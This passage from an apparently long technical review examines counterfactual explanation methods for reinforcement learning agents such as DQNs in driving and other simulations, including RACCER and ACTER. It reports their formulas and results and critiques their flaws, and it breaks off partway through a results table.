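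|---|---|---|---|
| holds speed | as recorded | 20 m | no |
| brakes | as recorded | 0 m | yes |
| brakes | reacts | 10 m | no |
| holds speed | brakes as if reacting | 30 m | no |

The total effect of braking on the gap is $10 - 20 = -10$ metres. The effect with the follower held as recorded is −20 metres and the effect through the follower is +10 metres, which sum to the total. But if we score only collisions, the total effect is 0, while the effect with the follower held as recorded is 1 and the effect through the follower is 0. These sum to 1 instead of 0 because log replay produces a collision that the follower would have prevented.

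The decomposition in the later paper always adds up. It starts from the alternative with all its reactions, then undoes the ego action while keeping those reactions, and measures how much the outcome changes. This is the reverse state-specific effect:

$$\text{total effect} = \text{effect through agents} - \text{reverse state-specific effect}$$

For the gap, this gives $10 - (30 - 10) = -10$, and for collisions it gives $0 - 0 = 0$.

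In one simulated sepsis case, a clinician followed the AI's recommendation to use mechanical ventilation at step 10, and the treatment failed. Giving vasopressors instead would have succeeded with an estimated probability of 82 percent. Triantafyllou and colleagues attribute 45.6 percent of this effect to how the AI and clinician would have acted afterwards and 54.4 percent to the patient's changed condition. An explanation that credits only the vasopressors therefore omits the later decisions, which account for almost half of the benefit.

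The method then divides the agents' part among individual agents using the Shapley value. It adds the agents' responses one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each agent the average change that its response makes. It divides the other part among the states along the way, according to how much knowing the noise at each state would reduce uncertainty about the effect. This second division can't be done in a simulator where the explainer knows all the random numbers, because no uncertainty is left to divide.

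### Explaining a choice through interactions

Other methods use interactions to explain why a driver acted as it did. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, which samples new behaviour. It returns to a time before the action the user asked about and simulates many possible futures, including some in which the ego vehicle takes the action again and some in which it doesn't.

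CEMA then looks for differences between the two groups. To find causes in other vehicles' behaviour, it trains a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, to predict the ego vehicle's action from features of the traffic, and ranks the features by importance. To find the ego vehicle's reasons, it compares average rewards in the two groups, such as the time taken to reach the destination. In one example, a car changes lanes after another vehicle cuts in and slows down. CEMA's explanation is that the lane change gets the car to its goal sooner, because the other vehicle is slower and decelerating.

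Applying CEMA to a DQN would require starting the simulations far enough before the decision for the traffic to develop differently. A trained DQN always takes the same action in the same state, so if the simulations start at the moment of decision, they all contain that action and there is nothing to compare. CEMA's rankings also need careful interpretation because they are based on correlations. If low sun makes one driver cut in and another react slowly, both behaviours may predict the ego vehicle's action even if the vehicle responded to only one of them.

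SimCARS-v2 changes a single driver's action instead. Howard, Hawes and Kunze (2025), in *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles*, applied it to recordings of human drivers. The method first estimates what a driver cared about when making a decision, such as speed, distance to the car in front or avoiding a collision. To do this, it simulates the available actions and fits weights that give the highest rewards to the actions whose outcomes most resemble what the driver did.

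The method then plans for this driver twice, once in the recorded situation and once in a simulated one where another driver continued their previous action. If the two plans differ by more than a threshold, SimCARS-v2 infers that the other driver's action caused the decision. In one scene, a car accelerates just before a second car merges into its lane. The simulation suggests that without that acceleration, the merging car would have had to slow down or risk a collision.

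Howard and colleagues tested the method on 115 scenes from German motorways. In each scene, they assumed that two cars close together in one lane influenced each other and that the other vehicles were independent. They report a best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.768, and a recall of 0.835. The F1 and recall figures may have been swapped, because the paper describes precision as the method's strength and recall as its weakness, but precision would be only 0.71 if both figures come from the same threshold.

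This test checks whether SimCARS-v2 finds the right pair of cars, not whether its imagined alternative is realistic, so the method can correctly identify who influenced whom from an unrealistic simulation. Where a lane branched, for example, it reported an interaction that probably did exist, but the car veered off the road in both simulated plans. Howard and colleagues suggest that this happened because the simulator had no default behaviour for the branch and the reward did not include staying in lane.

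*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) presents AXIS, in which a language model chooses the counterfactuals. The model sends queries to a driving simulator over up to ten rounds and drafts an explanation after each one. It can add or remove a vehicle, make a vehicle act differently at a chosen time, or look up what a vehicle was doing. In one example, a car moved left while a second car merged. According to one model's explanation, the first car stayed in its lane both when the second car didn't merge and when it was absent.

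Removing a vehicle is a different test from changing its behaviour, even though both lead to the same conclusion in this case. In the invented episode, removing the follower makes BRAKE completely safe, but doesn't show how that follower would have reacted.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten scenarios with up to five vehicles. Another model, Claude 3.5, scored the explanations. Using the simulator raised their perceived correctness for all five models, by 0.23 to 0.64 points on a five-point scale. Claude 3.5 also used the explanations to predict the vehicles' goals and next actions. With the simulator, goal predictions improved for four models and stayed the same for one, but next-action predictions got worse for three of the five.

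These accuracies have standard errors of about 0.1, so many of the differences could be noise. The comparison also favours AXIS on correctness, because Gyevnár and colleagues reported the round with the best combined score for preference and correctness. Explanations written without the simulator had no rounds to choose from. They acknowledge that a language model is a biased substitute for human judges, and they plan a study with people.

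### Which vehicle mattered?

In a crowded scene, an explainer may first need to identify which vehicle to vary. *CounterScene* (Jing, Hao and colleagues, 2026) takes recorded scenes in which nothing went wrong, looks for the vehicle whose behaviour kept the scene safe, for example by yielding at a junction, and alters its path to create danger. A model trained on recorded traffic generates the other vehicles' reactions.

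The method doesn't find this vehicle by trying alternatives for each one. It uses a formula. Where paths cross, the danger score is

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{\Delta t + 0.5}$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the relative speed and $\Delta t$ is the difference between the two arrival times in seconds. A vehicle with a relative speed of 10 m/s that arrives 2 seconds apart from the ego car scores 4. If it arrives only half a second apart, it scores 10. For vehicles in the same lane, the score is the closing speed divided by the smallest distance between them.

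Jing and colleagues compared ways of choosing the vehicle while keeping the rest of the method the same. Their formula led to collisions in 11.0 percent of cases, and a random choice in 10.0 percent. With 100 test scenes, that difference is too small to show that the formula finds the vehicle responsible for safety. The formula did distort the recorded traffic less, with an average deviation from the recorded paths of 0.721 instead of 1.024.

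The complete *CounterScene* method caused collisions in 22.7 percent of scenes over 8 to 10 seconds, compared with 12.3 percent for CCDiff, an earlier method. Neither number is the risk of a crash if the vehicle had not yielded, because Jing and colleagues generated 16 versions of each scene and kept the most dangerous one. Their method also steers the chosen vehicle to arrive at the same time as the ego car, whereas a driver who failed to yield might have passed well ahead of it. *CounterScene* can show that a crash was possible, which is useful for testing a driving system, but not how likely it was.

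*Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, a 2025 conference paper by Chen, Wang and colleagues, introduces EMAI, a method for measuring how important each agent in a trained team is. EMAI replaces some agents' actions with random ones while the others keep following their policies. A second set of policies learns whose actions to randomise at each step, and is rewarded for randomising as many as possible while keeping the team's reward close to normal. Agents whose actions are rarely randomised count as important. The method needs only black-box access and uses the agents' actions, not their Q-values.

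Chen and colleagues tested EMAI on seven tasks, including StarCraft battles and simulated football. They randomised the actions of the agent ranked most important and compared the change in reward with the change after randomising an agent picked by chance. The ratio ranged from 1.22 to 4.34 and was higher than for three other methods in every task. In a survey of 36 people, 75 percent found EMAI's choices closer to their intuition, and 58 percent thought they helped identify flaws in the team's strategy.

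An agent can be important in this sense without being at fault. In the invented episode with KEEP, if the neighbour tossed a coin to decide whether to stay in lane or cut in, the crash risk would rise from 0.2 to 0.5, while randomising the follower's reaction would change nothing. The neighbour is important even on the drives where it stays in lane, because staying in lane prevents a crash. Chen and colleagues also designed EMAI for teams that share a reward, which drivers on a road do not.

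None of these experiments explains a DQN in random traffic:

| Method | Whose behaviour it studied | What changes in the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| agent-specific effects | computed policies for sepsis treatment, programmed agents in a network | one action, with selected agents' responses |
| CEMA | driving planners | the whole future, sampled afresh |
| SimCARS-v2 | recorded human drivers | one driver's action, after which another driver replans |
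| AXIS | driving planners that search through possible moves | a vehicle's actions or presence |
| *CounterScene* | recorded traffic, with a learned model for reactions | one vehicle's path |
| EMAI | learned team policies | selected agents' actions, at random |

The methods tested on planners and recorded drivers could still be useful for a DQN, because the explainer can replace the ego planner with the trained network. But the tests do not show how well the methods would work after that change. A planner decides by comparing simulated futures, so these are a natural way to explain its choice, whereas a DQN chooses from learned estimates that may be wrong about those futures.

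### Did the other driver cause it, or should the policy have allowed for it?

After the crash in the invented episode, the developer may blame the neighbour for cutting in, while a critic says that the policy should have allowed for cut-ins. Both can be right. Provided the follower was quick to react, the crash would not have happened if either the neighbour had stayed in lane or the ego agent had braked. The cut-in and the failure to brake were then both necessary for the crash, so evidence that the neighbour caused it doesn't rule out the policy as a cause too.

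Dividing responsibility for the crash between KEEP and the cut-in does not settle the disagreement. Compared with a drive where the ego agent brakes and the neighbour stays in lane, neither KEEP nor the cut-in causes a crash alone, but together they do, so the Shapley value assigns half the responsibility to each. The split is the same whether neighbours cut in one time in five or one time in a thousand, although there is much less reason to design a policy to allow for cut-ins when they are that rare.

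Whether the policy should have allowed for a cut-in depends on how likely the cut-in was, what the agent could observe, and what it would have lost by taking the precaution. Under the original rewards, KEEP was the right choice, even though it contributed to the crash. A heavier penalty for crashes would make it the wrong choice, although the events on the road and their causes would be the same.

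The two explanations do conflict on drives where the follower was slow. On those drives, BRAKE would also have led to a crash, so choosing KEEP made no difference to whether one happened. The critic can still object to the policy's general risk, but such a crash is not evidence that braking would have helped.

The division is less clear when the ego agent influences the other driver. In highway-env, slowing down can let a neighbour cut in from a shorter distance ahead. If that leads to a crash, the ego agent's slowing down and the neighbour's cutting in are two steps in the same chain of events. An agent-specific effect can measure how much of the harm from slowing down passed through the neighbour, but not whether the neighbour should have waited. Triantafyllou and colleagues think their measure could improve judgements about accountability, but they want researchers to check that it agrees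 with human intuitions and norms before anyone uses it in practice.

We can also use norms to assign fault where the causal analysis doesn't settle it. In the braking example, the follower was 20 metres behind at 30 m/s, a gap of about 0.7 seconds. The two-second rule, which Howard and colleagues build into their reward, would require 60 metres, so by that rule a collision after the ego car braked would be largely the follower's fault. A careful policy might still brake more gently when a car is following closely, but only if it can see that car, and by default an agent in highway-env can't see a car 20 metres behind.

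## Can a nearby state show why the agent chose as it did?

A policy can allow for an aggressive neighbour only if its choice depends on something about that neighbour. An explainer can test what the choice depends on by changing the state slightly and running the policy again. A counterfactual state is as close as possible to the original, but in it the agent chooses a different action, called the target action. The 2025 edition of *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* found only five methods that explain choices this way.

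When the state in the invented episode records recent lane changes, altering only that entry gives a counterfactual state. The explanation is that the agent would have braked if the neighbour had changed lanes in the last ten seconds.

### Generating a different picture

When the state is an image, the smallest change that alters the network's output is rarely a useful explanation, because a search over pixels tends to find noise too faint for a person to see.

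Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, trained several networks together to produce visible changes to the game state. In one of their Space Invaders images, an enemy disappears and the agent moves right instead of moving left and shooting.

The method splits the agent's network in two. The earlier layers turn the screen into a list of 256 numbers, $z$, and the last layer turns $z$ into a probability for each action. A separate encoder compresses the screen into 16 numbers, and a generator rebuilds the screen from these numbers and the action probabilities. A third network, the discriminator, is trained to predict the action probabilities from the 16 numbers alone, while the encoder is trained to make this impossible. The generator must therefore get everything relevant to the choice from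 the action probabilities, so changing them changes the rebuilt screen.

Simply setting the target action's probability to 1 can produce an unrealistic picture, because the agent may never output such probabilities. Olson and colleagues therefore map $z$ to a more compact representation, $z_w$, and start from the point $z_w^0$ that corresponds to the original screen. They then look for a nearby point where the agent prefers the target action $a'$, by minimising

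$$\lVert z_w - z_w^0 \rVert^2 + \log\big(1 - \pi(a' \mid z_w)\big)$$

The first term penalises distance from the original, and the second falls as the target action becomes more likely. The generator turns the result into a picture. This process requires access to the agent's internal layers, which a black-box setting does not allow. The experiments also used A3C agents, which output action probabilities, rather than DQNs.

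*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) needs only the agent's actions. The method groups many recorded states by the action the agent takes in them, then trains a generator to translate a state from one group to another, much as image software turns a horse into a zebra. Training rewards the generator when the new picture looks real, when a discriminator assigns it to the target action's group, and when translating it back restores the original. The last requirement discourages unnecessary changes. In one example, a Pacman agent doesn't take the shortest path to a pill but does take it in a picture without the ghost, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost.

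The discriminator only imitates the agent, so the agent may not choose the target action in the finished picture. Validity, the share of pictures in which it does, was between 0.46 and 0.70 across five agents, compared with 0.17 to 0.28 for the method of Olson and colleagues. The two DQNs among the five scored 0.59 and 0.49, so an explainer who doesn't check the pictures would give a false account of a DQN's behaviour about half the time.

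The check takes only one query to the agent, but it has a weakness in these games. The agents receive four consecutive frames, which show how things move. GANterfactual-RL generates only one frame, so Huber and colleagues copied it four times for the check. Nothing moves in such an input, so the agent may respond differently than it would in play.

### Cars beside the road

A generated picture can also show something impossible. The 2025 survey reproduces one, made with Olson and colleagues' method, in which the agent is meant to move Ms Pacman left but she is missing from the screen.

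*Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2023) reports similar problems in simulated driving, where generated cars appeared beside the road. Its own method, PDCF, trains a small network to imitate the agent from a list of the vehicles' positions and speeds. PDCF changes this list until the small network chooses the target action. It then draws the corresponding picture and tests it on the original agent.

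| Method, for a DQN on the highway | Validity | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Olson and colleagues | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| GANterfactual-RL | 73.9% | 79.5% |
| PDCF | 87.4% | 1.8% |

The method of Olson and colleagues nearly always changed the DQN's action here, but it did so by changing almost the whole picture, so we learn little about what mattered to the agent. Validity, the share of altered pictures that change the action as intended, is informative only alongside a measure of how much of the picture changed. PDCF made far smaller changes, but on a roundabout its validity for the DQN was only 60.6 percent, compared with 81.7 percent for GANterfactual-RL.

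### Why a similar state may be out of reach

Even a realistic picture may show a situation that the ego agent could not have reached. For the car that could not move into the occupied left lane, a state with the car in that lane differs from the original in one feature, so a method that counts changed features treats it as very close. Removing the other vehicle makes the scene possible, but the ego agent could not remove it.

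Conversely, a state can look very different from the current one but be only one action away. After a second of braking, the ego car's speed and its distances to all the other cars may have changed.

An unreachable state can still show which features the policy responds to, although a DQN's output may be arbitrary in a state unlike any in its training data. Such a state cannot show how the agent could have avoided the crash.

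*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for explaining an agent's behavior to people who can change the environment but not the agent. If an agent fails to make coffee because someone moved an ingredient, for example, the explanation is a picture of the scene the agent would have needed. A model trained on the agent's experience in reverse order predicts this scene from the desired action and its result. The method builds on DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment, so an already trained black-box DQN would first need such a model.

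### Searching every nearby state

When a state is a short list of discrete features, the explainer can search nearby states directly, without a generator. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) does this and needs only the agent's actions. It defines the distance between two states as the sum of the differences in numerical features, plus 1 for each categorical feature that differs. The search starts at the original state and moves outward one unit at a time, querying the agent for its action in each new state.

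The search returns a robustness region and the minimal counterfactuals. The robustness region contains the states that the search can reach through single-unit changes without the agent's action changing. The minimal counterfactuals are the closest states in which the agent takes a different action. Validity is 100 percent because the search gets the action for every state from the agent itself.

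Suppose the state in the invented episode included the neighbour's chance of cutting in, in steps of 0.01, and the agent chose KEEP whenever that chance was at most 0.25. If the actual chance were 0.20, the robustness region would run from 0 to 0.25, and the minimal counterfactual would be 0.26. If the network overestimated the value of KEEP by 0.5, the agent would choose KEEP for chances up to 0.30, and the minimal counterfactual would be 0.31. STACHE would report either threshold correctly, but the developer could notice the error only if they knew that the threshold should be 0.25.

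Elashkin and Grumberg tested three DQNs at different stages of training on Taxi, a small deterministic game with 500 states. In one state, the taxi should pick up a passenger. The untrained DQN drove north into a wall, and its robustness region contained 9 states. The two trained DQNs picked up the passenger, and each had a robustness region of 3 states that differed only in the destination. This is sensible because the destination doesn't affect whether the taxi can pick someone up.

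In another state, the taxi should drive south towards its passenger. The half-trained DQN drove north, and its robustness region contained only the original state. The fully trained DQN drove south, and its region contained 125 states. A good policy can therefore have a small region for one action and a large region for another, so a region's size alone doesn't show whether a decision is sound.

Like the generated pictures, STACHE's counterfactuals may be states that cannot occur, as Elashkin and Grumberg acknowledge. In Taxi, for example, only 404 of the 500 states can occur. The exact search also has to visit the whole region, which may be impractical with many features, so they offer a shorter search that stops at the closest counterfactuals.

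### Reaching the state through actions

*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) uses actions instead of changes to features. It starts from the state the user asks about and looks for a sequence of actions that leads to a state where the agent chooses the target action. Gajcin and Dusparic call the explanation prefactual because the sequence leads forward. Their peer-reviewed 2024 version reports the same experiments.

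The method scores a sequence on three properties. Reachability, $R$, is the number of actions, scaled to between 0 and 1, where lower is better. Stochastic certainty, $p$, is the share of resampled runs in which the agent chooses the target action after the sequence.

Fidelity, $F$, measures how far the sequence departs from the agent's own preferences. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of an agent that needs a red or a blue key to open a door. It might be true that the agent would have gone to the door if it had collected the red key, but this is misleading if the agent prefers the blue one. For actions $a_1, \dots, a_k$ taken in states $s_1, \dots, s_k$,

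$$F = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{e^{Q(s_i,a_i)}}{\sum_{a} e^{Q(s_i,a)}}$$

The fraction, known as a softmax, turns Q-values into numbers that add up to 1, like probabilities. A lower $F$ is better. With $p$ as defined above, the intended loss is

$$L = \alpha R + \beta F + \gamma (1-p)$$

where positive weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ determine how much each property matters. With equal weights, and lengths divided by the maximum of 20 actions, two extra actions cost as much as a loss of 0.1 in certainty. RACCER can therefore prefer a short sequence that often fails to a longer one that usually works.

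### How the tree search works

Trying every sequence of up to 20 actions would take too long, so RACCER builds a tree of possible futures, with the original state at the root. In each of 300 iterations, it follows the tree downward. At a node $n$, it takes the action with the highest

$$W(n,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(n)}{N(n,a)}}$$

Here $W(n,a)$ is the average score of the states that followed action $a$, and $N$ is the number of visits. The second term favours actions the search has rarely tried, and the constant $c$ sets its weight.

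At the end of the path, the search tries every available action. One action can have several results in a random environment, so the search samples results and gives each its own branch. It scores each new state and updates the averages along the path back to the root. To estimate certainty, it reruns the whole sequence 10 times from the original state with fresh random draws, so the estimate is always a multiple of 0.1.

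After the last iteration, RACCER discards every state in which the agent doesn't choose the target action and returns the remaining state with the lowest loss.

### A softmax for an agent that doesn't use one

The fidelity formula treats the agent as if it chose actions at random according to the softmax, but a trained DQN always takes the action with the highest Q-value. For example, if one DQN has Q-values of 10 and 9 for its two actions and another has 1.0 and 0.9, both always take the first action. The softmax, however, gives that action a probability of 0.73 for the first DQN and 0.52 for the second.

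The two could be the same agent with rewards on different scales, since multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the Q-values by ten. If the agent takes its preferred action three times with these values, $F$ is 0.61 on the larger scale and 0.86 on the smaller one, although the agent behaves identically. $F$ should be 0 for a DQN that always takes the action with the highest Q-value. Changing the reward scale can therefore change which explanation RACCER selects.

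Dividing the Q-values by a small number before applying the softmax brings the resulting probabilities closer to the agent's behaviour. Samadi and colleagues divide by 0.01 when they train their small network to imitate a DQN. With Q-values of 1.0 and 0.9, the preferred action then gets a probability above 0.9999. But an exact measure of fidelity would give the worst score to every sequence that departs from the DQN's choices, leaving only states the agent might reach by itself. The softmax without this division is more useful as a rough measure of how strongly the agent prefers other actions to those in the sequence than as a probability.

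Gajcin and Dusparic call RACCER fully model-agnostic because it doesn't use the network's weights. For a DQN, however, the fidelity formula requires Q-values as well as actions. It also requires an environment that the explainer can reset to the original state and run repeatedly.

### Signs that disagree

The printed formulas contain errors that affect anyone implementing the method. The 2023 preprint defines stochastic certainty as the probability that the agent does *not* choose the target action, but estimates it as the share of runs in which the agent does choose it. The 2024 version changes the estimate to 1 minus that share, so the two equations agree, but lower values are now better, although the name suggests the opposite.

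Another problem remains in the 2024 version, which sets all three weights in the loss to −1 but selects the lowest loss in its final step. As written, that step would return the longest, least faithful and least certain sequence. Changing the weights to +1 would fix that step but break the tree search, which follows the highest scores. The reported sequences are short and fairly certain, so the program that produced them probably doesn't follow the printed formulas.

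### What the DQN experiments found

Gajcin and Dusparic tested RACCER on DQNs in two small random environments. In Stochastic GridWorld, an agent on a 5 × 5 board has to shoot a dragon, and the trees and walls that block its line of fire can grow back. In their version of Frozen Lake, the agent sometimes fails to move on icy squares. Neither environment has other agents that respond to the ego agent's actions, as drivers would.

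They compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL on fully trained DQNs and on DQNs that had received a tenth of the training.

| Environment and DQN | Method | State found | Realistic | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, fully trained | GANterfactual-RL | 100% | 76% | 0.58 |
| GridWorld, fully trained | RACCER | 75.4% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Frozen Lake, fully trained | GANterfactual-RL | 100% | 100% | 0.46 |
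| Frozen Lake, fully trained | RACCER | 80.75% | 100% | 1.0 |
| GridWorld, under-trained | GANterfactual-RL | 100% | 47% | 0.55 |
| GridWorld, under-trained | RACCER | 77.6% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Frozen Lake, under-trained | GANterfactual-RL | 100% | 100% | 0.20 |
| Frozen Lake, under-trained | RACCER | 43.5% | 100% | 1.0 |

RACCER always scores 1.0 on validity because it discards invalid states before returning any. The share of all requests that produce a valid state is more informative. For fully trained DQNs, RACCER returned a valid state for 75.4 percent of requests in GridWorld and 80.75 percent in Frozen Lake, compared with 58 and 46 percent for GANterfactual-RL. RACCER is still ahead on this measure, but by less than on validity. Gajcin and Dusparic point out that GANterfactual-RL was designed for images, which neither environment uses.

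When RACCER found nothing, it was often because a well-trained agent would never take the target action. This accounted for 80 of the 123 unanswered requests in GridWorld and 72 of the 77 in Frozen Lake. The remaining unanswered requests were 43 of 500 in GridWorld (8.6 percent) and 5 of 400 in Frozen Lake (1.25 percent, though both versions of the paper print 0.0125 percent).

A search that finds no matching state can still be useful to a developer. If it finds no state in which a car brakes hard, for example, the agent may never have learned to brake hard, though a search limited to 300 iterations can't prove this.

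The fully trained DQNs chose the target action in about 82 percent of resampled runs in GridWorld and 92 percent in Frozen Lake. The under-trained DQNs, which a developer is most likely to be debugging, did so in 74 and 93 percent. Gajcin and Dusparic conclude that RACCER performs comparably on both kinds of agent. This is true of the explanations it found, but for the under-trained agent in Frozen Lake it found them for only 43.5 percent of requests, about half the rate for the fully trained one.

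GANterfactual-RL scored between 0.98 and 1.0 on reachability, where 1 is the worst score. It produces states without a sequence of actions that leads to them, so Gajcin and Dusparic searched for each state in a tree of the agent's possible futures and gave it a 1 if it wasn't there. Most of the states were evidently not in the tree.

### A larger task

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) applies RACCER to a simulated bike-sharing system with five stations, random demand and 38 state features. The agent moves bikes between stations to prevent shortages. It was trained with PPO, which learns a policy directly, so the results don't show how RACCER would perform on a DQN in this task.

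RACCER and GANterfactual-RL each found an explanation for 99 percent of the 100 states tested. These requests were easier than the earlier ones because any change in the agent's action counted. All of the states RACCER generated obeyed the limits on how many bikes a station can hold, lend or be short of, compared with 82 percent of those from GANterfactual-RL. RACCER's tree search took 191 seconds per explanation. RACCER-Advance, a newer version that improves a population of action sequences over several generations, took 35 seconds. GANterfactual-RL took less than a millisecond, after more than 13 hours of training.

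### What the agent's choice leaves unexplained

A counterfactual state shows what the agent's decision depended on, so a developer can judge whether the agent follows a sensible rule. It doesn't show whether the target action would have prevented the crash. RACCER's stochastic certainty doesn't help with this, because it measures how often the agent chooses the target action, not what happens afterwards. In the invented episode, even if the agent were certain to brake, the car would still crash one time in ten.

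The user also has to decide which choice to ask about. If the crash was already unavoidable when the agent made its last decision, a counterfactual state for that decision could correctly explain a choice that did not affect the outcome.

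## Which earlier actions would have prevented the failure?

If a crash was already unavoidable at the agent's last decision, the explainer has to search earlier decisions for an action that would have prevented it. ACTER does this by rerunning the last few decisions before a failure with different actions. Gajcin and Dusparic released it as a preprint in February 2024. Gajcin's thesis, dated August 2025, does not include the work on ACTER but lists it as under review at a 2025 conference.

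### Rerunning the last few decisions

Let $x_n$ be the state in which the failure occurs, so $F(x_n) = 1$. ACTER goes back $k$ decisions, to the state $x_{n-k}$, and takes the actions that led from there to the failure:

$$A = [a_{n-k}, \dots, a_{n-1}]$$

It then searches for a counterfactual sequence $A^*$ of the same length that starts in the same state and avoids the failure. The horizon $k$ depends on the task. Going back a few seconds may be enough for a car crash, while a failed medical treatment may require going back months.

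ACTER tests each candidate action sequence under replayed conditions, to see whether it avoids the failure in that episode, and under resampled conditions, to see how often it avoids failure in general. A sequence that works only in the replay may have succeeded by luck, for example because a gap in traffic opened at the right moment.

The search needs the agent's recorded actions and a simulator, but it never queries the agent for actions or Q-values. Two agents that took the same actions before the same crash would therefore get the same explanation, even if they chose those actions for different reasons.

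### Five properties of a good sequence

Validity means that the new actions avoid the failure under the original stochastic configuration $P_T$:

$$V(A^*) = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad F\big(A^*(x_{n-k})|_{P_T}\big) = 0$$

Here $A^*(x_{n-k})|_{P_T}$ is the state that the sequence leads to. The formula checks the car's state at the time of the original crash, so a sequence that only delays the collision by a second also counts as valid. An explainer can catch such cases by running the simulation past that time.

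Proximity measures how much the actions changed. For discrete actions it is the share that differ, and for numerical actions it is the average size of the change:

$$P(A,A^*) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[a_{n-i} \neq a^*_{n-i}] \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} |a_{n-i} - a^*_{n-i}|$$

Sparsity is the number of changed actions:

$$S(A,A^*) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[a_{n-i} \neq a^*_{n-i}]$$

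For discrete actions, sparsity is $k$ times proximity, so the two properties are equivalent on the highway. The discrete formula also counts every replacement equally, so swapping speeding up for slowing down is no bigger a change than swapping it for holding the speed.

Stochastic certainty, which ACTER calls "stochastic uncertainty" although higher is better, is the probability that the sequence avoids the failure under a freshly drawn configuration $W$:

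$$S_t(A^*) = \Pr_W\big[F(A^*(x_{n-k})|_W) = 0\big]$$

Recency favours late changes, because people tend to imagine changing the most recent events. The last action before the failure has weight 1, the one before it weight 2, and so on:

$$R(A,A^*) = \frac{2}{k(k+1)}\sum_{i=1}^{k} i \cdot \mathbf{1}[a_{n-i} \neq a^*_{n-i}]$$

The preprint prints the last two formulas differently, apparently by mistake. Its recency formula lacks the factor $i$, so early and late changes get the same score. With $k = 5$, any sequence with a single change would score about 0.07 by this formula. But the preprint reports average recency between 0.09 and 0.31 for methods that always change exactly one action, so the program must have used some weight for time.

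Read literally, the certainty formula requires a sequence of actions to avoid failure in every configuration, so a sequence that succeeds in 85 of 100 reruns would score 0. The preprint's description and reported scores make sense only if the program computed the share of reruns in which the sequence avoided failure.

RACCER-Rewind, a related method in Gajcin's thesis, avoids both problems. It changes past actions to find a state where the agent would choose a target action. It defines certainty as a plain probability and measures recency by counting the actions from the first change to the end of the sequence.

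### How the evolutionary search works

Suppose the agent's last five actions before a crash were KEEP, FASTER, KEEP, KEEP, KEEP. Three invented alternatives all avoid the crash in the replay:

| Alternative | Proximity | Recency | Stochastic certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: KEEP, BRAKE, KEEP, KEEP, KEEP | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.7 |
| Y: KEEP, FASTER, KEEP, BRAKE, BRAKE | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.9 |
| Z: KEEP, BRAKE, KEEP, KEEP, BRAKE | 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.8 |

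Y dominates Z because it is at least as good on every property and better on two. Neither X nor Y dominates the other, since X changes fewer actions and Y is more dependable. RACCER's tree search would combine the properties into one score with fixed weights and return a single answer. ACTER returns both X and Y, so the user can choose between them.

To find such sequences, ACTER uses NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm for problems with several objectives. Validity is a constraint, so the search rejects any sequence that fails in the replay. The objectives are to minimise proximity, sparsity, recency and $1 - S_t$. The search has five steps:

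1. Create a population of sequences by making random changes to the original one.
2. Produce new sequences by combining parts of existing ones and randomly changing some actions.
3. Pool the old and new sequences and sort them into fronts. The first front contains the sequences that no other sequence dominates, the second contains those that only the first front dominates, and so on.
4. Fill the next population from the best front downwards. If a front doesn't fit completely, prefer sequences that differ most from their neighbours in their scores.
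5. Repeat for a fixed number of generations and return the first front.

The preference for unusual scores in step 4 stops the population from collapsing into near-copies of one solution.

For the highway environment, Gajcin and Dusparic used a population of 50 and five generations, so ACTER tried at most about 300 action sequences per crash. There are 3,125 possible sequences, because the agent chooses among five actions at each of five decisions. An explainer could instead test all 180 sequences that change one or two of the agent's actions. If none of them prevented the crash, preventing it would have required changing at least three actions.

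According to the thesis, NSGA-II needs careful tuning of the population size and horizon, and can be slow. The reruns take most of the time. With ten resampled runs per sequence, 300 sequences would take 3,300 simulations for one crash.

### The DQN experiments

Gajcin and Dusparic tested ACTER on two DQNs. The first drove a car in highway-env and could change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing. After 200,000 training steps, it crashed in 247 of 1,000 episodes. The second grew a tomato plant in a simulated farm with random weather. At each step, it either gave the plant 1 to 10 litres of water or harvested it. After 20,000 training steps, the plant died in 62 of 2,000 episodes. The horizon was five decisions on the highway and ten on the farm.

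No existing method proposed alternative sequences in the same way, so the researchers adapted five rules for finding important moments in an agent's behaviour. Each rule picks a state before the failure:

- HIGHLIGHTS picks the state with the largest gap between the highest and lowest Q-values.
- CERTAIN picks a state where the Q-values have low entropy, which means that the agent clearly prefers some action.
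- UNCERTAIN picks a state where they have high entropy.
- LOCAL_MIN picks a local minimum of the reward.
- LOCAL_MAX picks a local maximum of the agent's estimate of how good its state is.

The adapted methods then replace the action in that state with random alternatives and keep any that avoid the failure in the replay. Unlike ACTER, most of these methods need Q-values. Some of their rules for choosing the state also overlap. If an agent has only two actions, a large gap between the Q-values always means low entropy, so HIGHLIGHTS and CERTAIN would pick the same state.

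| Method, on the highway | Crashes with a valid sequence | Stochastic certainty | Share of actions changed | Recency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS | 23% | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| CERTAIN | 15% | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| UNCERTAIN | 53% | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| LOCAL_MIN | 20% | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
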